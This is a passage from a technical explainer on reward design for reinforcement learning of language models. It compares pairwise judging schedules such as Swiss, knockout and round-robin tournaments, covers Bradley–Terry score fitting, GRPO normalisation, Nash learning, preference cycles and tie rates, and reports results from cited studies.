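Like win rates, ranks discard the size of each win. In a group of eight, the advantages always run from 1.53 to −1.53 in steps of 0.44. A round-robin with a perfectly consistent judge would produce the same numbers.

### Swiss rounds and fitted scores

A Swiss tournament, common in chess, eliminates nobody and pairs players with similar numbers of wins in each round. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this format in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* to train models that fix software bugs. Automated tests mark each attempt as a pass or a fail, and then the policy itself, acting as the judge, compares attempts that had the same result.

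With fewer than five such attempts, the judge compares every pair. With n attempts, where n is five or more, the number of rounds is log₂ n rounded up, plus two, with a maximum of n − 1. Eight attempts therefore require five rounds of four comparisons, or 20 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. Six attempts require 15, the same number as comparing every pair.

For each pair, the judge names the better attempt and labels its preference slight, clear or strong, which gives the comparison a weight α of 1, 2 or 3. The program then finds the set of scores s that minimises

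−Σ α · log sigmoid(s_winner − s_loser) + (λ/2) · Σ s_i²

The first sum runs over all the comparisons and uses the same Bradley–Terry formula that trains a scalar reward model. Instead of training a network, the program fits one number for each attempt and uses these numbers only for the current group. The fit accounts for the strength of each opponent, so beating a strong attempt generally counts for more than beating a weak one. The second sum penalises large scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the score of an attempt that won all its comparisons would grow without limit.

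Wu and colleagues first standardise the fitted scores within the group. They then set any score within 0.5 of the average to zero, which keeps small and possibly accidental differences from affecting the policy, and squeeze the rest toward a maximum of 1 or a minimum of −1. A standardised score of 0.3 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes 0.54 and 1.5 becomes 0.96. Finally, they centre and rescale the remaining scores and use them as rewards.

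On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, a model trained with the full conversion fixed 33.2% of the faults, compared with 32.0% for one trained without the cut-off and the squeezing. This difference may be due to chance, since the standard deviation across three evaluations of the first model was 1.4 points.

### A circle of comparisons

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on a language model by the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a schedule that needs almost as few comparisons as using an anchor. It arranges the rollouts in a circle and compares each one with the next, so there are as many comparisons as rollouts. The judge sees each rollout twice, once in the first position and once in the second.

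Two wins or losses would give little information about a rollout's rank in a group of sixteen, so the schedule relies on a trained judge that also scores each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. A rollout's reward is the average of its two scores. This makes the method partly pointwise, since each score is meant to have a fixed meaning.

The judge also rates the pair from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better), but the program uses this rating only to break ties. If both responses score 3 and the rating is 2, their scores become 4.5 and 1.5. These tied responses end up three points apart, while two that scored 4 and 3 stay one point apart, so a tie on helpfulness can lead to a larger gap in reward than a clear difference.

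A later NVIDIA project, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), returned to comparing all pairs and combined the scores in the same way, citing the quality of the training signal. This suggests that its developers considered the extra comparisons worthwhile, but it doesn't show how much is lost by comparing responses in a circle.

### Judge calls and position bias

All these schedules can halve their judge calls by judging each pair in only one order, but position bias makes this risky. When Jia and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce training examples for Writing-Zero's judge, the model scored the first response higher about 60% of the time, even though the better response came first in exactly half of the pairs. Wu and colleagues choose the order at random, which turns the bias into noise instead of removing it. NVIDIA's circle does a little better because each rollout appears once in each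 position, so the bias largely cancels in its average.

Published call counts do not always include both orders of each pair. For eight groups of sixteen rollouts, *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a successor to ArenaRL, reports 960 calls for Pref-GRPO's round-robin, 240 for ArenaRL's knockout and 128 for scoring each rollout alone. The first two figures match one call per pair, so judging both orders, as ArenaRL's method requires, would double them.

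Calls also vary in length. The knockout made a quarter as many calls as the round-robin but used 39% as many tokens (1.52 million against 3.87 million), probably because ArenaRL's judge read the agent's reasoning and tool use, while the round-robin's judge read only final answers.

### Do cheaper schedules match the round-robin?

In ArenaRL, Zhang and colleagues tested five schedules by training a policy with each, using groups of eight rollouts, and treated the round-robin as the gold standard. Besides the schedules described above, they tried a double-elimination tournament with a random draw, in which a rollout drops out after two defeats. Their Swiss tournament had about log₂ N rounds, or three for a group of eight, and ranked the rollouts by wins without a fitted score.

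The test measured how often the trained policies beat a fixed set of answers to 250 travel-planning requests, 50 for each of five task types. It therefore shows how useful each schedule was for training, not how closely its rankings matched the round-robin's. The call counts in the table are based on judging each pair in both orders. The last column is the average over the four task types other than Search, which asks for places near a given location.

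| Schedule | Pairs | Calls | Overall win rate (%) | Search (%) | Other four tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy anchor | 7 | 14 | 27.8 | 41.3 | 24.4 |
| Swiss | 12 | 24 | 28.3 | 43.0 | 24.6 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 28 | 30.2 | 52.4 | 24.6 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 28 | 32.5 | 69.9 | 23.2 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 56 | 32.9 | 66.3 | 24.5 |

Before reinforcement learning, the policy won 16.4% of the time, so every schedule provided a useful signal. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the seeded knockout offers the best balance, because it comes within half a point of the round-robin with half as many comparisons.

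The overall averages support this conclusion, but the differences between the schedules come almost entirely from Search. On the other four types of task, all five schedules finish within 1.4 points of one another, with the seeded knockout last, so seven comparisons with an anchor worked about as well there as all 28. On Search, the seeded knockout leads the plain anchor by 28.6 points, which is too much to explain by the choice of 50 test requests. The gap could still come from chance variation in training, since the comparison appears to rest on one run per schedule.

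### Adding pass/fail checks

OpenRS adds the results of its programmed checks, such as a word count, to the score against the anchor:

R_i = s_i + γ · Σ φ_c(i)

Here φ_c(i) is +1 if rollout i passes check c and −1 if it fails, and γ sets the weight of the checks. A check that every rollout passes adds the same amount to each reward, so that amount cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean.

Suppose that A in the earlier group, which scored highest against the anchor, breaks a word limit that the others meet. With γ = 1, the rewards of A, B, C and D are −0.5, 1, 0 and 1, and A's advantage falls from 1.15 to −1.35, the lowest in the group. With γ = 0.1, the rewards are 0.4, 0.1, −0.9 and 0.1, so A still has the highest reward.

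Leaving red lines aside, two responses' scores against the anchor can differ by up to four points, and passing one check instead of failing it raises the reward by 2γ. A pass is therefore certain to outweigh any difference in the judge's scores only if γ is greater than 2. A developer who wants an absolute requirement can instead use the check as a gate, which Jia and colleagues also allow.

Wu and colleagues give an attempt a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing, then use the comparisons to adjust it slightly up or down. The largest possible adjustments for passing and failing attempts must add up to less than 1, so a failing attempt can never score higher than a passing one. In their main experiments, they adjusted only the rewards of failing attempts, by at most 0.15 in either direction.

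The bonus matters most when every attempt fails, because the tests alone would then give all attempts the same reward and therefore no advantage. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which would make the advantages in such a group as large as in one where some attempts had passed. Wu and colleagues describe an alternative formula that subtracts the average reward of the other attempts without dividing, so a small bonus produces only small advantages.

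To check whether the comparisons supplied real information, the researchers also trained a model with random bonuses of the same size. It fixed 30.9% of the faults, compared with 31.0% for training on the tests alone and 33.2% with bonuses from the comparisons. Some of the improvement may have come from showing the judge a correct fix for each fault, which has no equivalent in open-ended writing.

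## What does a policy maximise when its reward is a comparison?

A scalar reward model gives a response the same score whatever else the policy writes. A response's win rate also depends on the opponent, so it can change even if the response doesn't. The easiest way to see how this affects training is to work out which policy training would settle on under each reward.

### A fixed score and a fixed opponent

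With a scalar reward and a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy for a single prompt has a simple form, which Vojnovic and Yun set out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025):

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula follows from rewriting the objective as β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when the policy equals π*.

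Training therefore multiplies the odds of response a against response b by exp((r(a) − r(b))/β). With β = 0.1, a one-point lead multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000, and a five-point lead by about 5 × 10^21. Rufus-Air found an average gap of roughly five points between preferred and rejected responses in its arena dataset.

If the reward is instead a win rate against a fixed opponent, the same algebra applies with the win rate w(y) in place of r(y). Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so those of two responses differ by at most 1, and the best policy changes the odds between them by a factor of at most exp(1/β). For β = 0.1 this limit is again about 22,000, so if the starting policy writes one response a million times as often as another, the best policy still writes it at least 45 times as often. The limit barely constrains the policy when β is small. At β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun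 give as the default in a widely used training library, it is about 72 billion.

How a win rate levels off matters more than its upper limit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that leads its opponent by five points wins 99.3% of the time, and one that leads by ten points wins 99.995%. With β = 0.1, the extra five points multiply the policy's odds of producing the response by 5 × 10^21 under the scalar reward, but by only 1.07 under the win rate. A scalar model that overrates a response by many points can therefore shift the policy much further than a judge that wrongly declares it the winner every time. The judge's mistake still does harm, but it can't raise the win rate above 100%. Dividing all the scalar scores by 50 would weaken their effect, but the effect still wouldn't level off.

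*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) puts both rewards into one objective. The objective is the average of Ψ(q) minus the KL penalty, where q is the probability that a response beats one from a fixed opponent and Ψ is a chosen function. If Ψ leaves q unchanged, the policy maximises its win rate. If Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds, and preferences follow Bradley–Terry, then Ψ(q) is a difference in scalar scores. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains, the objective then has the same optimum as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to labelled pairs without a separate reward model.

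Raising a win rate from 90% to 99% adds 2.4 to its log-odds, but raising it from 99.9% to 100% makes the log-odds infinite, even though the first change adds 0.09 to the win rate and the second only 0.001. A response that has won all three of its recorded comparisons has an observed win rate of 100%, so if the reward is the log-odds, its reward is infinite and a KL penalty with any finite β cannot offset it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude, with a synthetic example as their experimental support, that DPO and training on a scalar reward can both over-train despite the KL penalty, and that using the win probability itself avoids this.

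Maximising reward and maximising win rate can favour different policies even when a scalar reward describes every preference perfectly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that amounts to a choice between a safe style and a risky one. The safe style always produces a response with a score of log 2, or 0.69. The risky style produces a brilliant response with a score of log 9, or 2.20, one time in three, and otherwise a poor one with a score of 0. The risky style has the higher average score, 0.73 against 0.69, so a policy that maximises reward chooses it. But the safe response beats the poor one two times in three and the brilliant one two times in eleven, so it wins 50.5% of comparisons overall, and a policy that maximises win rate chooses the safe style. The conflict arises only if some restriction, such as a strong KL penalty, stops the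 policy from writing the brilliant response every time.

### When the opponent is the current policy

Most schedules for comparing rollouts take the opponent from the policy's own group. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general form of this method, called self-play preference optimisation. The reward for a response is its win rate against responses from the current policy, and a round-robin estimates that win rate from a small sample.

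A policy's average win rate against itself is always one half, because every win for one response is a loss for another. Training can't raise that average, but it can still make progress because each update holds the opponent fixed. Suppose a policy writes responses A and B equally often and the judge always prefers A. Half of A's opponents are B, which it beats, and half are A, against which it wins half the time, so A has a win rate of 0.75 and B has one of 0.25. The update makes A more likely. Once the policy writes A 80% of the time, the win rates are 0.6 and 0.1. Their average, weighted by how often the policy writes each response, is still 0.5, and A still leads by 0.5, so the reward favours A as strongly as before.

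The average reward during such a run stays flat however much the policy improves, so measuring progress requires a fixed opponent, such as the starting model.

Munos and colleagues write the update for a response y and an opponent's response y′ as

∇ log π(y) · (P(y beats y′) − 1/2 − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)))

The first factor is the direction that makes y more likely, and the bracket determines how far to move. Subtracting one half does the same job as subtracting the group's mean in GRPO. The updates balance out at a policy that satisfies

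π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(w*(y)/β) / Z

where w*(y) is the win rate of y against π* itself. The policy appears on both sides, so this is an equation to solve, whereas the formula for a scalar reward gives the answer directly. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy, and each gains from winning comparisons and pays for drifting from the starting model. At the equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Munos and colleagues prove that with the KL penalty there is exactly one. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics for players who favour better options without always choosing the best one.

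A policy that plays against itself can stay closer to its starting point than one that plays against a fixed opponent with the same β. In the example with two responses, A leads B by 0.5 throughout, so with β = 0.1 the odds of A over B rise by a factor of e^5, or 148. If the starting policy produces A 1% of the time, the equilibrium policy produces it 60% of the time. Against a fixed opponent that always loses to A and always beats B, the lead would be 1 and the policy would end up producing A 99.6% of the time.

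### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose a judge always prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No scalar reward can reproduce these verdicts, because it puts the responses in a single order, but the game still has an equilibrium. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium is the policy that writes each response a third of the time. Against this policy, each response beats one of the three, loses to one and draws with itself, so its win rate is one half. Against any other mix, some response has a win rate above one half. For instance, if the policy writes A half the time and B and C a quarter each, C's win rate is 62.5%.

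Majority preferences can form a circle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of people, each of which cares about only one pair of responses and is indifferent between the others. One group (30% of the population) prefers the second response to the first, another (35%) prefers the first to the third, and the last (35%) prefers the third to the second. The best-fitting scalar reward puts the first response slightly ahead, so a policy that maximises it without a penalty writes only that response. The equilibrium policy writes the three responses 35%, 35% and 30% of the time, which Munos and colleagues consider a better reflection of a divided population. It is also more stable, since a small shift in the sizes of the groups changes the mix slightly but can make the policy trained on the scalar reward switch to a different response.

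Swamy and colleagues prove that policies trained on a scalar reward or with DPO can miss the equilibrium of a lopsided circle like this one. In their proof, the policy starts from equal probabilities, and the scalar reward can favour one response, two equally or all three equally. None of these gives a mix such as 35–35–30. They confirmed this in a small simulation with three options, where self-play found the equilibrium almost exactly, while training on a learned reward usually settled on one option.

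Finding the equilibrium is harder than defining it. If the policy writes too much A, the updates favour C, then B, then A again. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of the policies across training approaches the equilibrium, but the last one may not be close to it. In one of their experiments, a simulated four-legged robot chose where to stand, and each position lost to those in the segment just ahead of it. The robot walked in circles throughout training. Its positions matched the equilibrium only on average, but a developer normally releases a single policy.

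Munos and colleagues address this with Nash-MD, a method that changes the opponent to a blend of the current policy and the starting policy. They prove that after T steps the KL divergence of the current policy from the equilibrium is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). With β = 0.1, this bound falls below 0.1 after about 8,000 steps. The proof assumes an idealised policy that stores a separate probability for every response. They also cite a proof that ordinary self-play with a KL penalty converges, but at a speed that depends on the probability of the starting policy's rarest response, which is tiny for a language model.

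They then tried different opponents while training a small model to summarise online posts, and had a much larger model compare the summaries. The policy trained only against the fixed starting model beat that model 94.3% of the time. The policy trained against itself beat the starting model 98.3% of the time and won 78.9% of comparisons between the two policies. A third policy, trained against a blend of itself and the starting model with 12.5% weight on the starting model, beat the self-play policy 59.2% of the time.

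Munos and colleagues suspect that the policy with the fixed opponent had overfitted to the preference model that supplied its reward. Overfitting probably isn't the whole explanation, because the policy also did worse than self-play on its own training objective (93.3% against 98.1%). If it had fully optimised that objective, no other policy could have scored higher. Perhaps the reward gave it too little signal, since nearly every response wins once a policy is well ahead of a fixed opponent.

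### How written criteria create circles

A judge with a rubric can still produce circular preferences if it chooses new weights for each pair, even if all its verdicts are consistent. Suppose that three plans for Lisbon differ on two criteria. Plan A is best for naps and worst for walks, plan C is the reverse, and plan B is in the middle on both. When the judge compares neighbouring plans, it gives naps three times the weight of walks, so it prefers A to B and B to C. When it compares C with A, the long walks in A seem decisive, so it reverses the weights and prefers C.

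| Comparison | Naps: verdict (weight) | Walks: verdict (weight) | Score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | +1 (3) | −1 (1) | 0.5 | A |
| B with C | +1 (3) | −1 (1) | 0.5 | B |
| C with A | −2 (1) | +2 (3) | 1 | C |

Keeping the weights at 3 and 1 throughout would have reversed the last result and put the plans in the order A, B, C.

The circle also makes the reward depend heavily on the anchor. If A is the anchor, C scores highest and B lowest, but if B is the anchor, A scores highest and C lowest. Which plan the policy learns to prefer therefore depends on which rollout the program happened to pick as the anchor.

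Fixed weights do not always produce a consistent ranking. Munos and colleagues give an example of three people who score three responses on consistent scales, yet whose majority votes form a cycle. Three equally weighted criteria can also produce a cycle if the judge records only which response is better on each. One criterion might rank three plans A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three criteria. Verdicts that record the size of each difference avoid this, as long as the weights stay fixed and the differences add up (if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A must lead C by 2). A scale that stops at 2 cannot record larger differences, so its verdicts may not add up.

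If a circle of preferences comes from a divided population, a developer has a reason to want a mixed policy, since each response has its supporters. That reason doesn't apply if the circle comes from a judge changing its weights, because the mix then represents nobody's preferences. Neither Munos and colleagues nor Swamy and colleagues measured how often a language-model judge produces circles by changing which criteria it uses. Noise can also make circles appear where none exist. In the summarisation experiment, three of the trained models beat one another in a circle, but each won only about 51% of the time, which is well within the 2.3-point margin of error around an even split.

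### What GRPO does to each reward

The targets above assume that the reward reaches the policy unchanged, but GRPO first subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. With two rollouts, this turns any two unequal rewards into +1 and −1, so scores of 17 and 12 give the same advantages as scores of 17 and 16.9. A scalar reward model used with groups of two therefore acts as a pairwise comparison, although its scores can never rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

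Vojnovic and Yun show that in this case the reward term of GRPO equals 2P − 1, where P is the probability that a response from the new policy beats one from the policy that generated the group. Nash learning maximises P itself, so the two reward terms differ only by constants. Subtracting 1 doesn't change which policy is optimal, but doubling P makes the KL penalty relatively weaker. If both methods used the same form of KL penalty, a β of 0.1 in GRPO would correspond to 0.05 in Nash learning.

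The penalties also differ. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the KL divergence with a formula that has the right average value but the wrong gradient. Near the point where training settles, this penalty acts like the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the starting policy's responses. It penalises the policy heavily for dropping responses that used to be common, but only lightly for adopting one that used to be rare. The limit of exp(1/β) then no longer applies. Suppose there are two possible responses, the judge always prefers A, and the starting policy writes A once in a million times. With β = 0.1 and groups of two, the ordinary KL penalty would hold A to about 2% of responses, whereas GRPO's penalty would let it reach 90%. A real run might never get there, because the policy has to sample A before training can make A more likely.

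With very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation σ has the same effect as replacing β with βσ. As the policy settles on one kind of response, its rewards become more alike, σ shrinks and the penalty weakens further. The division also removes the effect of how strong a preference is. The table applies Vojnovic and Yun's formulas to a policy that starts by writing A and B equally often, with β = 0.1. In the last column, the reward is a win rate over enough comparisons to remove the noise.

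| How often the judge prefers A to B | Final share of A, groups of two | Final share of A, very large groups |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 71% | 99.8% |
| 75% | 91% | 99.8% |
| 100% | 95% | 99.8% |

With groups of two, a nearly indifferent judge moves the policy much less than a certain one, because its verdicts often cancel out. In a very large group, if the policy still writes both responses equally often, the win rates settle at 0.525 and 0.475 for the nearly indifferent judge and at 0.75 and 0.25 for the certain one. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns both pairs into +1 and −1. With groups of 8 or 16, the difference between the judges' effects should fall between these two cases.

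Scalar rewards lose the same information. With the division and a very large group, a lead of 0.1 points and a lead of five points both bring A to 99.8%. Without the division and with an ordinary KL penalty, the smaller lead would bring A to 73% and the larger to almost 100%. Vojnovic and Yun show that subtracting only the mean and using the ordinary KL penalty restores the standard target for a scalar reward, apart from a factor of 1 − 1/G. Their analysis ignores clipping and describes only where training would settle, so a run that stops early may produce noticeably different figures.

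### No measure of absolute quality

Comparisons within a group cannot show whether all of its responses are bad. Suppose four responses to a medical question all recommend a dangerous dose. The judge still prefers the clearest and best organised one, which can earn the same advantage as the best of four excellent answers. A criterion for accuracy does not help, because every response fails it equally.

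GRPO would discard information about the absolute quality of responses even if the reward contained it, but pointwise rewards at least leave a record. If all four responses score 0 out of 6 on a rubric, a program can skip the group or alert a developer. A scalar reward model's score is less informative because its zero is arbitrary, but a rise in the average score for the same prompt still suggests progress by the reward model's standard.

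With a pairwise judge, this information has to come from outside the group. A program can discard groups in which every rollout fails a factual check, or the judge can compare the rollouts with a reference answer of known quality. If every rollout loses to the reference, the group is probably poor, but the policy can't learn anything from the win-or-loss results alone.

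## When do comparisons separate responses better than scores do?

A pairwise judge doesn't measure absolute quality, and its verdict can change when the two responses are shown in the opposite order. Its advocates accept these drawbacks because they expect it to be better at telling the rollouts in a group apart, which is what GRPO needs most. In ArenaRL, Zhang and colleagues argue that a judge that scores each rollout alone loses this ability during training, a failure they call discriminative collapse.

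### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has four steps:

1. As the policy improves, its rollouts for the same prompt become more alike.
2. A pointwise judge gives them scores in a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1.
3. The noise in the judge's scores is then about as large as the real differences in quality.
4. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies the noise along with everything else.

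From then on the policy learns mostly from accidents of grading, and its performance stalls or declines.

A narrow range of scores is a problem if the judge rounds them so that different responses get the same score, or if noise is larger than the differences between the scores. The narrow range does no harm by itself, because GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation within each group, which spreads them out again.

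Suppose the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.03. If the real differences between rollouts have a standard deviation of 0.12, noise accounts for about 6% of the variance in the advantages. If the real differences shrink to 0.03, noise accounts for 50%, and if they shrink to 0.01, it accounts for 90%. Dividing by the group's standard deviation leaves these shares unchanged but gives the group that is 90% noise as much influence on the policy as the group that is 6% noise. Subtracting only the mean would make the update from the noisier group about a quarter of the other's size.

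Converting comparisons into ranks doesn't avoid this, since ranks also discard the size of the differences. So if comparing helps, it must do so at the third step, by making the verdicts less noisy.

Judging two responses in one call could separate them better than scoring them in separate calls if much of the noise comes from the judge being stricter in one call than in another. For example, if strictness varies between calls with a standard deviation of 0.04 and the judge makes a further error of 0.02 on each response, the gap between scores from separate calls has an error of 0.063. When the judge scores both responses in one call, the strictness cancels and the error falls to 0.028. But if all the noise is specific to each response, scoring them together doesn't reduce it. A preference for long responses, which Zhang and colleagues list among the sources of noise, doesn't cancel either.

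### How large is the noise?

Zhang and colleagues measured the noise on the rollouts for one example query during training. They scored each rollout once to find the spread within the group, then scored each one repeatedly to see how much its score varied. They describe the noise as "comparable" to the spread.

This may understate the problem. A single round of scores already contains noise, so the scores are more spread out than the real differences. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 and the noise had one of 0.04, the standard deviation of the real differences would be only 0.03, because the variances add. If the two were equal, there would be no real differences, and no judge could rank the rollouts. One query is also weak evidence for a claim about training in general. Zhang and colleagues rely on earlier work in decision theory for the claim that comparisons are more stable.

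A judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts on separate criteria can be much more consistent. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, had GPT-5.5 judge every criterion three times. On average, 1.27% of verdicts differed from the consensus. On a rubric of eight equal criteria, independent errors at that rate would add noise of about 4 percentage points to the total, while passing one more criterion raises it by 12.5 points. Consistent verdicts aren't necessarily right, since a judge could make the same mistake every time. Still, the third premise depends on which judge gives the scores and what it has to score.

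ArenaRL's training results only partly fit the argument. Pointwise rewards with GRPO left the policy's win rate on travel planning at 16.4%, the same as before reinforcement learning, while the tournament raised it to 41.8%. However, the pointwise judge read only the final answers, while the tournament's judge also read the reasoning and tool use. Discriminative collapse should also set in after a policy has improved, but the policy trained with pointwise rewards did not improve, and a policy with such a low win rate has hardly converged on excellent answers. Its rollouts may have been alike from the start because the earlier supervised training taught it to imitate a set of examples, which would explain the failure even though the policy had not improved.

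### What tie rates show

Comparisons, like scores, can fail to separate rollouts. In OpenRS, the pairwise judge declared ties in about 30% of comparisons at the start of training, and the rate later rose to 45%. The same 235-billion-parameter judge tied on only 7% to 20% of pairs in public benchmarks.

Benchmark pairs are easier to judge because their makers choose one better and one worse response, whereas rollouts all come from the same policy. The rise in ties during training supports the first premise, that rollouts grow alike, but it also shows that comparisons, like scores, have trouble separating similar responses. At a tie rate of 45%, about three of the seven comparisons in a group of eight would be ties with the anchor, so about half the group, including the anchor, would share one reward.

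A judge that guessed at random in each order would contradict itself half the time, so a 45% tie rate is uncomfortably high. How often the judge is right depends on how the errors arise, which can't be determined from the tie rate alone. If the judge favours the better response with the same probability in both orders, and the two runs are independent, a 30% tie rate means it is right 82% of the time in each run, and a 45% tie rate means it is right 66% of the time. Of the comparisons that produced a winner, 95% would be correct in the first case and 79% in the second. Alternatively, the judge might be reliable on 55% of pairs and go by position on the rest, in which case every winner would be correct.

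Pointwise rewards produce ties too, when two rollouts earn the same total. Yazdani and colleagues found that 5.8% of pairs were tied on medical prompts and 20.6% on science prompts. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports higher tie rates on similar subjects with smaller judges.

| Setting | What counts as a tie | Share of pairs tied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRS, training | No winner after judging in both orders | About 30%, rising to 45% |
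| OpenRS judge, public benchmarks | No winner after judging in both orders | 7–20% |
| Yazdani and colleagues, medical | Equal rubric totals | 5.8% |
| Yazdani and colleagues, science | Equal rubric totals | 20.6% |
| ShanghaiTech study, medicine and science | Equal rubric totals | 26–38% |

The studies in the table used different prompts, policies and judges, so the table doesn't show that scoring separates responses better than comparing does. OpenRS compares rollouts with an anchor, while the pointwise figures cover all pairs in a group. Most importantly, OpenRS often records a tie because the verdict failed a check. The pointwise judges had no such check, so a gap of one criterion counted as a difference even if a second reading would have reversed it.

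The tie rate also depends on the number of criteria and their weights. Five pass/fail criteria of equal weight allow only six different totals, however many rollouts there are. With the Lisbon weights of 3, 2 and 1, a plan that meets only the criterion on naps ties with one that meets only the criteria on short walks and opening hours. Finer weights would break that tie without any change in the judge's verdicts on the criteria.

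A judge that produces few ties can still be noisy. Adding a tiny random number to every score would remove all ties without adding any information, and even a poor scalar reward model almost never produces a tie. The measure that matters is how many pairs a judge ranks in the same order when it judges them again.

Many ties don't necessarily ruin training. The ShanghaiTech researchers give the example of a group in which six rollouts score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. More than half of its pairs are tied, but the update still pushes the policy away from the two worst responses. When they had the judge in one setup skip its usual critique and give only a verdict, the share of tied pairs on medical prompts rose from 34.8% to 69.4%, and the share of groups with no differences at all rose from 6.2% to 38.8%. The trained policies still scored almost the same on both medical tests (0.262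 against 0.261, and 0.323 against 0.321), so the number of ties wasn't what limited performance.

### Getting more from the same verdicts

Yazdani and colleagues separate tied rollouts without comparing them. They borrow from item response theory, which psychologists use to work out a student's ability from the questions the student got right. Each criterion has a difficulty b, the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing, and a discrimination a, which sets how sharply that chance rises with quality. A response of quality z passes with probability

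P = Φ(a (z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and the program updates it during training. The reward is the value of z that best explains all of a rollout's passes and failures, given a normal prior that holds z near zero.

Suppose two criteria carry equal points and both have a discrimination of 1, but one has difficulty 0 and the other has difficulty 2. One rollout passes only the easier criterion, and another passes only the harder one. Their totals are equal, but with a prior variance of 1 their inferred qualities are 0.43 and 0.62, because the model counts passing the harder criterion as better evidence of quality.

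This method reduced the share of tied pairs in all 12 combinations of dataset and policy, by 2% to 58%. It can do little when the judge gives two rollouts the same verdict on every criterion. Such agreement is common because 52% to 81% of criteria received the same verdict across a whole group. In a test with equal discrimination for all criteria, when both rollouts in a pair had passed the same number of criteria, the model separated 83.3% of the medical pairs but only 39.3% of the science pairs.

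Most of the new distinctions seem to be real. When the judge evaluated the responses again, the share of pairs that stayed separated in the same order was 5.4 percentage points higher with comparisons than with rubric points. In simulations, the method preserved the correct advantages better when errors fell on particular criteria, but slightly worse when they fell evenly on all of them.

The effect on policies was uneven. Compared with ordinary rubric points, the method raised the share of criteria satisfied by 1.7 percentage points with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 0.1 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but lowered it by 0.2 with a smaller Qwen model. Each condition had one training run, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

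A rubric's points reflect how much each criterion should matter, but the inferred quality weights each criterion by how much passing it reveals about the response. A parent who gave naps the highest weight might object to a reward that prefers a plan without naps because that plan met a rarer requirement. The model also assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, though Yazdani and colleagues suggest that rubrics with real trade-offs may need several.

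### Ratings against true or false

Changing the judge's output format is a simpler way to make pointwise scores finer. In the ShanghaiTech study, Zhang and colleagues compared true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. They kept the rest of training fixed and used two small policies, two judges and two subjects, with two tests per subject, for a total of 16 matched comparisons.

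Ratings gave the higher average score in 10 of the 16 comparisons: seven of eight with the stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b, but only three of eight with the weaker one, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. If the two formats were equally good, ratings would score higher in at least 10 of 16 independent comparisons 23% of the time, so the overall count is weak evidence. The result with the stronger judge is more convincing, although its eight comparisons aren't independent (each trained policy was scored on two tests) and several of the gaps are smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

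Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight training setups, which fits the view that finer scores give GRPO a more informative training signal. But they weren't consistently more accurate when Zhang and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts with those of three larger models. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four setups, yet they trained better policies in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings from the weaker judge were more accurate in three of four setups but usually trained worse policies.

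The two accuracy figures are calculated differently. A true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong, while a rating one point away from the larger models' average still counts as 90% agreement. Stability is scored the same way, and ratings did better on it in seven of eight setups. A judge that wavered between 6 and 7 for the same response would count as at least 90% stable, but if every response in a group deserved about 6.5, its ratings would put them in random order. GRPO would then turn that order into full-sized advantages.

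The share of tied pairs also rose when Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct assessed all the criteria in one call instead of one at a time. On science prompts, it went from 32.5% to 57.0% for one policy and from 26.3% to 63.6% for the other. The share changed much less with the stronger judge. If a pointwise judge can't tell responses apart, having it assess each criterion separately may therefore be enough to fix the problem.

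### The case for scoring each response alone

A criterion-by-criterion score contains more information than a preference. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that anyone who knows which criteria two responses satisfy can add up the points to find the winner. Knowing which response won doesn't reveal which criteria either one satisfied. For example, if a rubric asks for a correct answer and supporting reasoning, a preference can't show that the winner had the answer but lacked the reasoning.

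This holds for the preference the rubric implies, which may not be the one people have. Two responses can both satisfy "explains the reasoning clearly" even if one explains it far better, and the labels would not show that difference. A pairwise judge like the one in OpenRS also gives a verdict on each criterion, not just a single preference. However, a verdict of zero doesn't show whether both responses passed or both failed.

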